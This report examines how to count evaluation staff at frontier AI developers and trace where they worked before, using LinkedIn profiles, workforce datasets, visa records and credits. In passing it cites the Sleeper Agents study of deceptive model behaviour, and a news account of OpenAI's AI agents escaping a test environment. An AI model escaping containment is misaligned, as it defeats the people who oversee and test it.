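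Some of the evidence is old. A survey whose respondents often named security experts as a pressing need and the fullest public account of hiring for AI governance both date from 2023, before AI models could find serious software flaws at scale. That ability has probably changed what companies want from security staff. In AI governance, some employers now want people who understand both policy and technical subjects such as evaluations. More recent work supports the claim that senior researchers are in short supply, but it relies heavily on interviews with hiring managers and on information from a few organisations that publish a lot. None of the evidence includes a count of unfilled evaluation jobs.

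## Professional profiles and employment records

Professional profiles can show who took the jobs that companies advertised. Most are on LinkedIn, where people list their own employers, titles and dates. They include staff who are never named as an author or credited, but people choose what to disclose, and evaluators may have reasons to disclose little.

### From profiles to a headcount

A profile count starts with everyone who lists the developer as their current employer. Researchers pick out the likely evaluators by title and description, then remove duplicates and former staff. What remains includes some people who don't do evaluations and misses some who do. A simple formula corrects for both:

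true count = profiles found × share correctly classified / share of staff found

Suppose a search for a company's evaluators returns 70 profiles. Six are duplicates and four belong to former staff, which leaves 60. The researchers check each person's papers and website and find that 45 (75%) are evaluators. To estimate how many evaluators the search missed, they take 20 whom they already know from another record, look for them among the 45, and find 12 (60%). Of the other eight, two have no profile, one still lists an old employer, and five have titles that don't mention evaluations. The estimate is therefore 60 × 0.75 / 0.60 = 75 evaluators.

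This is another form of the two-list method used with the author lists, since 45 × 20 / 12 is also 75, and it has the same weaknesses. With only 20 known evaluators, chance could put the share found anywhere from 39% to 78%, which gives a count of 58 to 116. The known evaluators are also likely to be prominent people with full profiles, which would make the estimate too low.

### Why evaluators are hard to find

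Many technical staff at frontier developers have the title "Member of Technical Staff", whether they train models or test them. Including the title in a search will return hundreds of people who do other work, but leaving it out could miss most of the evaluators. A job description can show which work someone does, but many people list only their employer and title. Team names also go out of date. Since the reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team, a profile that mentions Preparedness could describe a current job or one that ended in July.

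Late profile updates will tend to exaggerate the share of evaluators hired externally. An external hire has to add a new employer, but someone who transfers from another team may keep the same employer and title and change nothing. People who test for biological or cyber risks may also hide their project or employer for security reasons, which would make the share of machine learning engineers on a team look larger than it is.

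Reporting a minimum is safer when nobody knows how many people a search has missed. In *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*, Wayt used LinkedIn and X to count the former Google employees xAI had hired since 2023, and reported "at least 40".

### The consultancy study

The most carefully tested profile count in this area covers staff at IT consultancies rather than frontier AI developers. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many skilled machine learning researchers work at these consultancies, to see whether the firms could take on AI safety work. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403, which had about 3.27 million employees on LinkedIn. Most of the 403 firms had fewer than 100 employees, but the 20 largest accounted for most of the total headcount.

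Schons and colleagues first wrote a definition of a skilled researcher as someone who could train a model such as GPT-2 from scratch, turn a described method into working code, and find out why training had gone wrong. Two people independently rated 585 CVs against this definition and judged that 153 met it. Schons and colleagues then tested keyword filters and language models on the same CVs.

| Method | Experts found | Non-experts wrongly accepted |
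|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter (wanted and unwanted terms) | 30% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 17% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 73% | 13% |
| Six methods combined | 79% | 7% |

The combined method used three keyword filters and three language models, each of which classified every employee as an expert or not. A statistical model combined the six answers, allowing for the tendency of language models to make the same mistakes. It also used an assumed base rate of experts that depended on company size: 10% for companies with fewer than 100 employees, 5% up to 1,000, 1% up to 10,000 and 0.1% above that. For companies without language-model ratings, Schons and colleagues simulated individual answers from the total number of keyword matches and halved the resulting estimate.

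The median estimate was 1,121 experts, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. The top of that range is almost 13 times the bottom. With the same relative error, an estimate of 75 evaluators would have an 80% interval of 17 to 212.

#### Why the base rate matters

The base rates are needed because experts and evaluators are both rare. Suppose a classifier as accurate as the combined method were applied to a company with 5,300 employees, 30 of them evaluators. It would find 24 of the evaluators and wrongly flag about 390 others, so only 6% of the people it flagged would be evaluators. In the test set, where a quarter of the CVs belonged to experts, about 79% of the CVs flagged as experts' were correctly classified. The "share correctly classified" in the formula must therefore come from checking the profiles flagged at the company itself.

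A poorly chosen base rate can dominate the result. For Anthropic, Schons and colleagues had only keyword matches, and their median was 9 experts among 2,000 employees, which they call implausibly low. The assumed 1% would give 20 people, and halving that gives 10, so the assumptions alone would have produced almost the same estimate without any profiles. For OpenAI, the median was 96, with an interval of 61 to 173, although even the most selective of the six methods had flagged 175 people. The interval allows for variation around the assumed rates, but not for the possibility that those rates are wrong for a frontier developer.

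Error rates measured on one set of CVs may not hold for another. GPT-5 Mini wrongly flagged 13% of the non-experts in the test set as experts. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 850 of OpenAI's 6,500 listed employees, but it flagged only 454 people in total, experts included. This is probably because a company has many recruiters, lawyers and salespeople whose CVs are easier to reject than the typical CV in the test set.

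#### What a study of evaluators would need

The consultancy filters would not work for evaluation staff. The basic search required a mention of machine learning or a similar term, which many biologists' profiles lack. One filter counted "evals" in a person's favour, but another rejected anyone whose profile contained "specialist", a word in the title of a job OpenAI has advertised, "Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist". A new test set would need to include biologists and security engineers among the evaluators, and people who work on safeguards or product quality among the non-evaluators.

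The test would also need to be larger. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on 432 non-evaluators, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%. At the company with 5,300 employees, that would mean 37 false matches, more than the number of real evaluators. The test should use CVs that played no part in choosing the keywords. Schons and colleagues chose their keywords from 421 of the 585 CVs and then tested the filters on all 585, which probably made the filters look better than they were.

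Unlike most profile counts, the study checked some companies by giving them a real task. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, 20 applied, and eight were invited to a three-day trial to implement a method for removing knowledge from a model. Three companies, all of which scored above 90%, were fully recommended for technical safety work, and two others were recommended with conditions.

The trial is good evidence that some of these companies have capable staff, but weak evidence for the figure of 1,121, because the companies volunteered and 57 of the 97 were not among the 403 consultancies. A better way to check a method for counting evaluators would be to test it on a team whose size is public, such as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. If a profile search for late 2025 found 40 members instead of the 15 reported by the team's head, the method would need fixing before anyone applied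 it to OpenAI.

### Commercial workforce data

Several firms collect profiles on a large scale and sell the analysis. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, tracks more than 650 million professionals. The figures that SignalFire, Revelio Labs and Live Data Technologies have published about AI developers do not appear to separate safety or evaluation roles from other jobs. Olson counted 373 people in safety roles at four developers, but did not count evaluators separately.

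Revelio Labs publishes headcounts for individual companies. Its *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives a total of 4,747 in June 2026 and divides the staff into sales and marketing (36%), finance and operations (35%) and engineering (29%), with no category for research. Paying customers can get finer categories, but these may not help much. In data from about 2024, PARAT, a free tool from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that draws on Revelio's data, showed 11 "AI workers" at Anthropic and 97 people in a broader technical group. Revelio's own total for the company passed 1,000 in 2024.

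The low numbers may be partly due to missing recent hires, but the categories are also a problem. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* warns that the usual methods, which sort people by occupation or skills, can include too many loosely related jobs and miss the newest technical roles. Evaluation work is new and spread across several occupations, so counts of evaluation staff are likely to contain both errors.

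A fourth firm, Zeki Data, covers a group closer to evaluation staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies in August 2026. The count included members of technical staff but left out managers and non-technical staff, so it would miss the head of an evaluation team and perhaps some threat modellers. Zeki also sorted people by expertise, and found that 19.2% of those who had left Google DeepMind in the past year specialised in language and multimodal models, compared with 15.6% of those who had joined. Zeki might be able to create a similar category for evaluations, but the published results don't include one.

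Company-wide data can help estimate turnover among evaluation staff. SignalFire found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). At OpenAI's company-wide rate, an evaluation team that had hired 12 people in that time would have lost about four of them. Evaluators may leave at a different rate, though, and these figures predate the reorganisations of 2026.

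Figures on where recruits came from don't show what kind of work they did there. TalentProfile (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Live Data Technologies found about a quarter of OpenAI's hires came from Google. A former Google employee could have worked on safety, capabilities or advertising.

#### Checking the totals

If a provider's total for a company is badly wrong, its figure for a small team within it is unlikely to be reliable. The table compares Revelio's totals with figures from other sources.

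| Company | Revelio Labs | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2023 | 729 | 300 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 8,532 | More than 4,000 |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | 4,747 in June | About 5,300 on 30 September |

The figure of 300 comes from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, an undated article apparently from 2023. Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline* gives the figure of more than 4,000, which both it and TalentProfile take from Business Insider. Anthropic's figure of 5,300 comes from its share-sale filing and is the most reliable of the three.

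Revelio's totals were about twice the reported ones in the first two cases. Former staff, people who never worked there, and contractors who list the company as their employer could explain part of the gap. Revelio places 133 of Anthropic's employees in Sub-Saharan Africa, with a median salary of $14,000, which suggests that some of them are not ordinary staff. However, the salaries are estimates, and the totals from Business Insider may have been out of date.

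Agreement between two profile counts is weak evidence that either is accurate. Schons and colleagues found about 6,500 OpenAI employees on LinkedIn in August 2025, and Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 6,413 for the third quarter of that year. Both probably rely heavily on the same profiles, so false claims of employment would affect both counts.

Revelio did much better on Anthropic in 2026. Its June figure also suggests that Palazzolo's total for May was out of date, since growth from 4,747 to 5,300 would be about 180 people a month instead of over 500. The lower rate implies a little over one hire per closed job posting, which is more believable than the three or more implied by Palazzolo's total. This lower ratio depends on Revelio's count including few people who don't work at Anthropic.

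Revelio Labs lists OpenAI under more than one legal entity. Its main record is filed under "OpenAI Foundation" and classed as a financial services company. A second record, *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?*, lists 464 employees in December 2025. Using only one record could miss staff, while adding the two could count some people twice.

### Matching names

Researchers also use profiles to find out whether someone named in a paper or credit still works for the developer. A name alone is rarely enough to identify the right profile. LinkedIn has more than 1.2 billion profiles, so a name shared by one person in a million would appear on about 1,200 of them. Filtering by employer removes most of these, but it also removes the right person if their profile is out of date.

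Published databases contain mistakes of this kind. LLMpeople, an online atlas of AI researchers, connects 18 people to OpenAI's o1 system card and labels all of them "OpenAI". One of them leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, according to the biography in the same entry. The atlas doesn't explain how it made the connection. A program that read only the label would count this person as OpenAI staff, and if it compared the label with an accurate record from Anthropic, it could also record a false move between the two companies.

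There is a broader error in the atlas's LLMpeople entry for Anthropic. The entry gives a total of 134 researchers and shows 24 of them, but ten of the 24 are not current staff, judging by their biographies. Several are academics or researchers at other organisations who wrote a paper with Anthropic, and others are former employees or interns. If the same share applied to all 134, about 78 would work there now. Of the 14 who appear to be current staff, three have the title "member of technical staff", with no team given.

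A safer rule is to accept a match only when the name and at least one other fact agree, such as a previous employer, a university or a personal website that lists the paper. Two researchers should judge difficult cases independently and count uncertain matches separately. If 40 names produce 30 firm matches to current employees, four uncertain ones and six failures, then between 30 and 34 of the people traced are still at the company. The six failures are not evidence of departures.

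### US work-visa records

Visa records rely on information from employers rather than on what employees write about themselves. Before a US employer can hire someone on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, it must file a Labor Condition Application with the Department of Labor. The department publishes data from these applications, including the employer, job title, occupation, place of work, wage and dates, but not the worker's name. It publishes similar data on employers' applications to sponsor workers for permanent residence.

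The records are official, but employers supply the job titles, so a "Member of Technical Staff" is no easier to classify here than on LinkedIn. Pay is not much help either, because filings list salary but not shares, which can be a large part of pay at these companies. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, far above an ordinary engineering salary. Location is more useful because it can show that a company is hiring for a particular office.

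Many evaluators don't appear in these records. US citizens and permanent residents don't need a visa, and some foreign staff use other routes, such as the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability or the work permission students can get after a degree. Staff in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, are also missing. Evaluators who work with classified information are likely to be US citizens, so the records may be especially incomplete for biosecurity and national security specialists.

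The number of applications can also differ from the number of employees, because one application can cover several jobs, some never lead to a hire, and the same person may need a new one to extend a visa or move to another office. Suppose a company files 12 applications over three years, each for one job with "evaluations" in the title. Three are extensions for people already counted and one doesn't lead to a hire, which leaves eight people. If a quarter of the company's evaluators have this visa, the total is 32, and if 40% do, it is 20. This count misses evaluators with generic job titles, so the true number would be higher.

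Changes in visa rules can alter the number of H-1B applications even when hiring stays the same. In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions, which gave companies a reason to recruit in other ways. Fewer applications after that date would be weak evidence that an evaluation team had stopped growing.

### Privacy and the limits on collection

LinkedIn's user agreement forbids scraping, the automated copying of profiles. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a US appeals court found in 2022 that scraping public profiles probably did not break the federal law against hacking. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached the user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. A researcher who scrapes public profiles can therefore face a breach of contract claim even if the scraping doesn't violate the hacking law.

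Schons and colleagues avoided doing their own scraping by using LinkedIn's paid search tools for the keyword counts and buying full profiles from Bright Data, a data company. Researchers who buy data still have their own duties, particularly in Europe. EU and UK data protection law covers a person's job history even when that person has made it public. Researchers need a legal basis for using it and must collect no more than they need. They also normally have to tell people that they hold it, with exceptions such as when contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort for a research project.

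Even if it were compiled lawfully, a list of named people who test whether models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks would be useful to spies, criminals and harassers. It would also combine facts that each person may have been happy to publish separately. Reporting the number of evaluators and their backgrounds doesn't require publishing names, so it is safer to keep the names in a secure working file, delete them once the matching is done, and publish only totals.

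Totals can still identify people when a team is small. In a team of 15, an entry such as "one virologist from a government laboratory" may let colleagues, recruiters or a hostile government identify the person. A common precaution is to merge any category with fewer than five people into a larger one. Frequent updates are also a risk, because if a table shows six biologists in June and five in July, anyone who knows the team can tell who left. Publishing once a year, with figures rounded to the nearest five, would make that much harder.

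## Where evaluation staff worked before

Researchers can use the names in papers and credits to trace people's earlier jobs as well as their current ones. They usually look up every author in a publications database, note the affiliations listed over the years, and count how many authors came from each institution. Nobody appears to have done this for evaluation staff, but two researchers have done it for a Chinese AI developer, and their study shows what the method could reveal about an evaluation team.

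### Tracing careers from author lists

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 people credited on five papers by the developer DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, which had profiles for 211 of these people and affiliations for 201. Among the 201 with affiliations, 111 (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had been at a US institution at some point.

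Affiliations are unknown for 22 of the 223 people, so the true share who spent their whole careers in China could be anywhere from 50% (111 people), if none of the 22 did, to 60% (133 people), if all of them did. The same calculation puts the share with US experience between 22% and 32%. By June 2026 the sample had grown to 356 authors across seven papers, but only 271 had known affiliations. The share of those 271 with purely Chinese careers had barely changed, at 53.5%, but with more affiliations unknown, the true share for the whole sample could be anywhere between 41% and 65%.

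The people missing from the data are unlikely to be typical. Ten of the original authors had an OpenAlex profile but no listed affiliation, and they had published an average of 4.4 works, compared with 61 for all authors with profiles. Zegart and Johnston suggest that these ten were junior researchers. A study of evaluators would probably miss similar people, along with security engineers who have never written an academic paper.

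Some of the career records in the study may belong to other people with the same name. Fifteen authors had a current US affiliation, and the institutions included a children's hospital and a drug company, which are unlikely employers for people who had recently worked on a language model. Of the 49 authors with US experience, 31 had only one year of it. They may have made short visits, but a single paper by a namesake could also produce a one-year record.

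This method is hard to use on evaluation teams mainly because publications give an author's employer but rarely their team. Someone who moves from alignment to evaluation at OpenAI will have "OpenAI" as their affiliation before and after. OpenAlex could therefore help identify people who came from a university or a rival company, but it could not show whether internal transfers came from safety or capabilities teams.

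Publication dates are also a poor guide to when someone started a job. DeepSeek's first paper listed 53 contributors, such as data annotators and compliance staff, who were not among its authors. Forty of them became authors on later papers. An evaluator's first paper could likewise appear long after they joined the team, so a researcher who used its date as a start date might mistake an existing employee for a recent hire.

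### The 17 evaluators credited on o1

The 17 people whom OpenAI credited with o1's preparedness evaluations are a better starting point, because the credit is for specific work. To classify them, a researcher would need to find each person's last job before they began evaluating models, using company biographies, personal websites and earlier papers. An alignment paper written at OpenAI would suggest a safety team, and a credit for pre-training an earlier model would suggest a capabilities team. Someone who went straight from a doctorate to Preparedness would be an external hire.

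No published study appears to have classified the 17 this way, so there are no reliable totals for any of the three origins. Many of the 17 may have an online biography that would show where they worked before. Until someone collects that information, the share from safety teams could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, as could the other two shares.

The available evidence does not establish anyone's previous job. The three evaluators who also have credits for reasoning research may have done both kinds of work at once. One of the 17 also probably matches an author of the March 2023 GPT-4 report, which suggests that at least one of them was at OpenAI before the Preparedness team existed. But that person could have come from a safety team, a capabilities team or neither.

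In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) named ten people who had left OpenAI after working on AGI safety, the effort to keep future AI systems with broadly human-level abilities from causing a catastrophe. One of the ten is also among o1's preparedness evaluators. This person may have moved from alignment to evaluation before leaving. However, Goldman's main source, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, may have counted evaluation as AGI safety work, in which case there was no move.

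A partial tracing would still be useful, because it would limit the possible answers. If a group has N people, of whom s came from safety teams and u are untraced, then:

lowest share from safety teams = s / N

highest share from safety teams = (s + u) / N

The table applies this to the o1 list, with invented results after the first row.

| Traced | From safety teams | Untraced | Lowest share | Highest share |
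|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 12% | 53% |
| 14 | 3 | 3 | 18% | 35% |
| 17 | 4 | 0 | 24% | 24% |

Tracing one more person narrows the range by about six percentage points. Eight people in the second row came from somewhere other than a safety team. Finding one more such person would show that fewer than half of the group came from safety teams, even with six people still untraced.

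The untraced people may differ from the traced ones, because alignment researchers tend to publish and keep personal websites, while security specialists may do neither. The traced group would then contain too many people from safety teams. Assuming that the two groups are alike would give an estimate of 20% in the second row. The full range is safer because it doesn't rely on that assumption, though it does require that the traced people are classified correctly.

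### Leaders' careers

Team leaders' careers are much better documented. Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, completed a doctorate at Oxford in 2020 on machine learning, causality and interpretability. He had worked in 2019 on a machine learning and biology project at X, Google's laboratory for experimental ideas, and briefly at the healthcare company Babylon. From July 2020 to July 2022 he advised the UK Prime Minister on AI, research funding and technology security. He joined Anthropic in November 2022.

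Graham was hired externally from a government job, but he trained as a machine learning researcher. He also co-authored *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of whether deceptive behaviour in language models survives safety training, so someone who relied on that paper might wrongly conclude that he had transferred from an alignment team. He describes his current job on his CV as both evaluating and enhancing the capabilities of models, so it does not fit neatly into one category either.

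OpenAI's Preparedness team has had at least three heads. One was Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor who joined the company in May 2023 and later formed a team to reduce AI risks, according to *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023). He counts as an external hire if OpenAI recruited him for that work, but as an internal transfer if he started in another role. The same article reported that he resigned after the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days and led Preparedness until July 2024, so a database built from news reports might record this brief departure.

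OpenAI then moved Madry to work on reasoning, though Fortune (2025) reported that safety remained a related part of his job. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness, while Tejal Patwardhan managed it day to day. In April 2025 Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team, returning to technical work after years in management. The vacancy OpenAI advertised that December therefore followed Candela's departure rather than Madry's.

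Dylan Scandinaro became OpenAI's head of Preparedness in February 2026. He had previously worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. He counts as an external hire, but he moved from one developer's safety staff to another's, so his hiring added no one to the field. About five months later he began working on the implications of AI that improves itself. That could still involve evaluation, since self-improvement is one of the risks Preparedness tests for. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) describes his departure as head as the only change to the team.

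Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, now oversees its Preparedness work. WIRED reported that she led other safety teams at the company before becoming interim head of safety systems in July 2026. Her appointment is the clearest example of a leader coming from a safety team. However, she also has a research credit on o1, and her job covers much more than evaluation.

| Leader | Earlier job | Route into the role | Later move |
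|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham | Adviser to the UK Prime Minister | External hire | None by December 2025 |
| Aleksander Madry | Professor at MIT | External hire or internal transfer | AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Unclear | Unclear | Healthcare applications |
| Dylan Scandinaro | AI safety at Anthropic | External hire | Self-improving AI |
| Saachi Jain | Head of other OpenAI safety teams | Internal transfer, safety | None by August 2026 |

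These five people are a poor sample of evaluation staff. Four of them worked at one company, and companies choose leaders partly for their ability to manage people, brief governments and speak to the press. Graham's experience in Downing Street is more relevant to those tasks than to building a virology test. A former government adviser could lead an evaluation team made up almost entirely of software engineers.

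Leaders may also change jobs more often than their staff. Candela ran Preparedness for about eight months and Scandinaro for about five, while SignalFire found that OpenAI as a whole had kept 67% of the people it hired over two years. The o1 evaluators also appear repeatedly in later credits, whereas almost nobody would have stayed for a year if the team had turned over as quickly as its leaders.

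### Transfers from safety teams

Former members of several closed OpenAI safety teams may have moved into evaluation work. The Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more intelligent than people, closed in May 2024 after both its leaders left. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI, closed that October. The Mission Alignment team closed in early 2026. Public accounts give little detail about where the remaining staff went.

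| Team | What happened to its staff |
|---|---|
| Superalignment | OpenAI placed members in other research projects, and some continued similar work |
| AGI Readiness | Its leader resigned, at least one colleague later left, and other departments took in the team |
| Mission Alignment | OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams |

OpenAI's explanation suggests that most of the Superalignment team did not move into evaluation. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's members more closely into its research, according to IBNS's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024). Kokotajlo likewise told Goldman that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Some members could still have transferred to Preparedness, but both accounts would be strange descriptions if most of the team had gone there.

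OpenAI's AGI Readiness team was a less likely source of people to build technical tests, because much of its work concerned policy. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left the company. According to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*, his close colleague Rosie Campbell announced that she was leaving too, after almost three and a half years. Both departures are losses to OpenAI's safety staff, but neither is evidence that people moved into evaluation.

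The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team shows how little outsiders can learn from news reports about where staff go. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making sure that very capable AI benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a company spokesperson couldn't say exactly where they had gone, only that they were doing similar work. Anywhere from none to all seven could have joined an evaluation team, and if that team was small, seven people could have made up a large part of it.

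Adding up the people in closed teams would therefore give a misleading estimate of transfers. Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of OpenAI's 30 or so AGI safety staff remained in August 2024. That is close to the 17 evaluators on the o1 page, but there is no reason to think they were the same people. Many of the 16 may never have been on the Superalignment team, and the evaluators include at least one person who had already left by then.

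Other safety researchers left for alignment work at a different company. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in August 2024 that he was joining Anthropic to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. By February 2025 he was moving again, to a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, according to Fortune (2025). Findings about where staff went therefore depend on when a study was done. A study from late 2024 would list Schulman in safety research at Anthropic, while one from a few months later would list him at a start-up whose plans were not yet public.

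The best evidence that evaluation staff come from safety teams is thus a handful of individual cases. Jain led other safety teams before overseeing evaluation, and one of o1's evaluators may have previously done alignment research. These cases show that some evaluation staff come from safety teams, but they are far too few to tell whether the share is 10% or 60%.

### Moves to and from capabilities teams

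The clearest public example of a move between evaluation and capabilities work is Madry's, from evaluation to capabilities. There appears to be no equally clear public example of someone moving the other way within the same company. Such moves may not be rare, since journalists have a reason to report that a company has reassigned its head of catastrophic risk but are unlikely to report that an engineer has stopped working on training and started building hacking tests.

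The three o1 evaluators with reasoning credits are possible examples, but one of them may have started in evaluation. When OpenAI launched the Preparedness team, a forum user called leopold, who described its members as colleagues, mentioned two early members by first name. One was Patwardhan, and the other shares a first name with one of the three. If they are the same person, they were probably testing models before most of the work on o1, so the research credit is weak evidence that they came from a capabilities team.

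OpenAI merged safety and research under Mia Glaese in July 2026. This may make such moves harder to spot, because an evaluator could stay on the same team but start helping model trainers more often.

The job postings list overlapping skills, which is a reason to expect some transfers in both directions, but the number depends on whether people want to move and whether their managers let them.

A useful test would take the people credited with capabilities work on an earlier model, such as GPT-4, and look for them in later evaluation credits. It would also take o1's evaluators and look for them in later research credits. Searching in only one direction would be misleading. If five researchers had become evaluators and six evaluators had become researchers, the first search alone would suggest that evaluation was taking a growing number of people from capabilities research, even though capabilities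 teams had gained one person overall.

### External hires

Evaluation teams can draw on many kinds of outside employer, and individual cases are easier to find than totals. Graham came from government and Scandinaro from a rival developer. Madry came to OpenAI from a university, although his first role there is uncertain. The evidence about other routes is more indirect:

- Training programmes are a likely source of junior staff. One of the two fellows who co-wrote Anthropic's post on smart contracts, for example, may since have joined the staff.
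- Contract work may lead to a job. If OpenAI later employed either of the two known contractors on MLE-bench, their previous job would arguably have been evaluation itself.
- Security and biosecurity specialists usually need experience that AI companies have only recently begun to provide. Whoever filled OpenAI's biosafety job probably gained most of the required eight years of experience elsewhere, even if they were already at OpenAI in another role.
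- Independent evaluators and government AI institutes employ people who already know how to test models. Someone hired from METR or the UK's AI Security Institute would add to a company's evaluation staff without adding to the total number of evaluators in the world.

A former academic on an evaluation team has papers and perhaps a thesis, and a security researcher may have given conference talks or received public credit for finding software flaws. Someone who did classified work on biological threats may have no public record. An estimate based mainly on papers would therefore overstate the share of staff from universities and understate the share from government laboratories.

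An external hire may also have come from safety research. In the post about Preparedness, leopold encouraged readers of a forum popular with AI safety researchers to apply, and hoped the team would hire people who really understood the risks of very capable AI. A recruit who applied because of that post could have come from a safety non-profit.

Recording the previous employer and the previous field separately solves this problem. The table shows an invented evaluation team of 20.

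| Previous employer | Worked on other safety research | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Elsewhere | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Most of this team came from outside the company, and only 20% transferred from its safety teams. But 45% had previously done other safety research, either at the company or elsewhere. The 20% figure would be the right one for judging the effect on the company's alignment research, and the 45% figure for judging the effect on the field. Measuring how many people had entered evaluation for the first time would require a separate row for independent evaluators.

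### People missing from today's records

A search of current profiles finds only the people who stayed, which causes survivorship bias if staff from some backgrounds leave more often than others. Suppose an evaluation team had 20 members in 2024, ten from safety teams and ten from elsewhere. By late 2026, six of those from safety teams and one of the others have left. A search would find four people from safety teams among the remaining 13, or 31%, although half of the original team came from safety teams.

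The error is easy to correct if the departure rates are known. Four of the ten people from safety teams stayed (40%), as did nine of the other ten (90%). Dividing the number who stayed in each group by the share that stayed gives the original numbers, 4 / 0.4 = 10 and 9 / 0.9 = 10. But nobody has published departure rates for evaluators by background, so the only way to find them is to start with an old staff list and trace everyone on it, including those who have left.

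At least four of the seven people listed under "Safety Leadership" on the o1 page have since left OpenAI or moved to other work there, so a search for its safety leaders in late 2026 would probably miss them. Lilian Weng left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, Johannes Heidecke left in July 2026, and Madry and Candela moved to other work in the company. WIRED reported that Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and risen to head of safety systems, which makes him an unusually clear example of a career within OpenAI's safety teams.

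David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also resigned in October 2026. He wrote that AI companies were not doing enough to reduce the technology's risks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story. He argued that AI developers should copy the layers of backup used in nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

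Within a week of that resignation becoming public, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The researchers disputed this, and one said they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Another said he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment.

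None of these four people appears in the reports as a member of an evaluation team, so counting them as lost evaluators would be wrong without more information, although the researcher who dealt with METR worked closely with outside evaluators. Their departures matter more for a study of safety staff, because a list compiled in November would omit all four. A survey of the remaining staff would also underestimate how many had been worried about a company's approach if people with such worries are more likely to leave.

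News reports introduce the opposite bias. The o1 evaluator with a possible background in AGI safety is easy to identify because Goldman named people who had left OpenAI. Goldman would not have named an evaluator with the same background who stayed. News stories can therefore make safety researchers look too common among leavers, and current profiles can make them look too rare on the original team. Using the same sources for everyone on a dated list avoids both problems.

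### Whether evaluation has drained other safety research

It is somewhat plausible that evaluation has drawn staff away from other safety research. Both suit people who understand language models and worry about their risks. A developer has to test its next model whether or not it has made progress on alignment, so if the same managers control both budgets, they may give evaluation first choice of staff.

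A transfer alone does not establish a loss, because the person might not have stayed in their old job. Suppose six alignment researchers move to an evaluation team. Without those openings, two would have left the company and one would have joined a capabilities team, so the move costs alignment research three people rather than six. If the company then hires two alignment researchers it would not otherwise have hired, the net loss is one:

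net loss = transfers who would otherwise have stayed − extra replacements = 3 − 2 = 1

Staff records can also understate how much evaluation work takes from other safety research. If a company asks many alignment researchers to spend a little time on evaluations before each release, its alignment research can shrink, but no profile or contributor list would show a transfer. Evaluation teams might also hire new graduates who would otherwise have gone into interpretability. These graduates would count as external hires with no previous safety job, so the records wouldn't show the loss to interpretability.

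At OpenAI, the best-documented fall in other safety research has a different explanation. Kokotajlo thought the people who left in 2024 had mostly given up individually, as the company moved towards products and away from research on making very capable AI safe. He also described growing pressure on people who wanted to publish research about AI risks. He had left in April 2024 as a critic of the company and couldn't speak for everyone who resigned, but nothing in his account suggests that evaluation was attracting people away. He thought staff who focused on AGI safety and preparedness were losing influence.

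The order of events at Superalignment also fits poorly with the idea that evaluation drained researchers from the team. Its leaders left, the company closed the team, and the remaining members then moved to other projects. If some of them joined Preparedness, evaluation may have kept them in safety work after their team closed. The case for a drain would be stronger if researchers had left for evaluation while Superalignment was still open and struggling to replace them.

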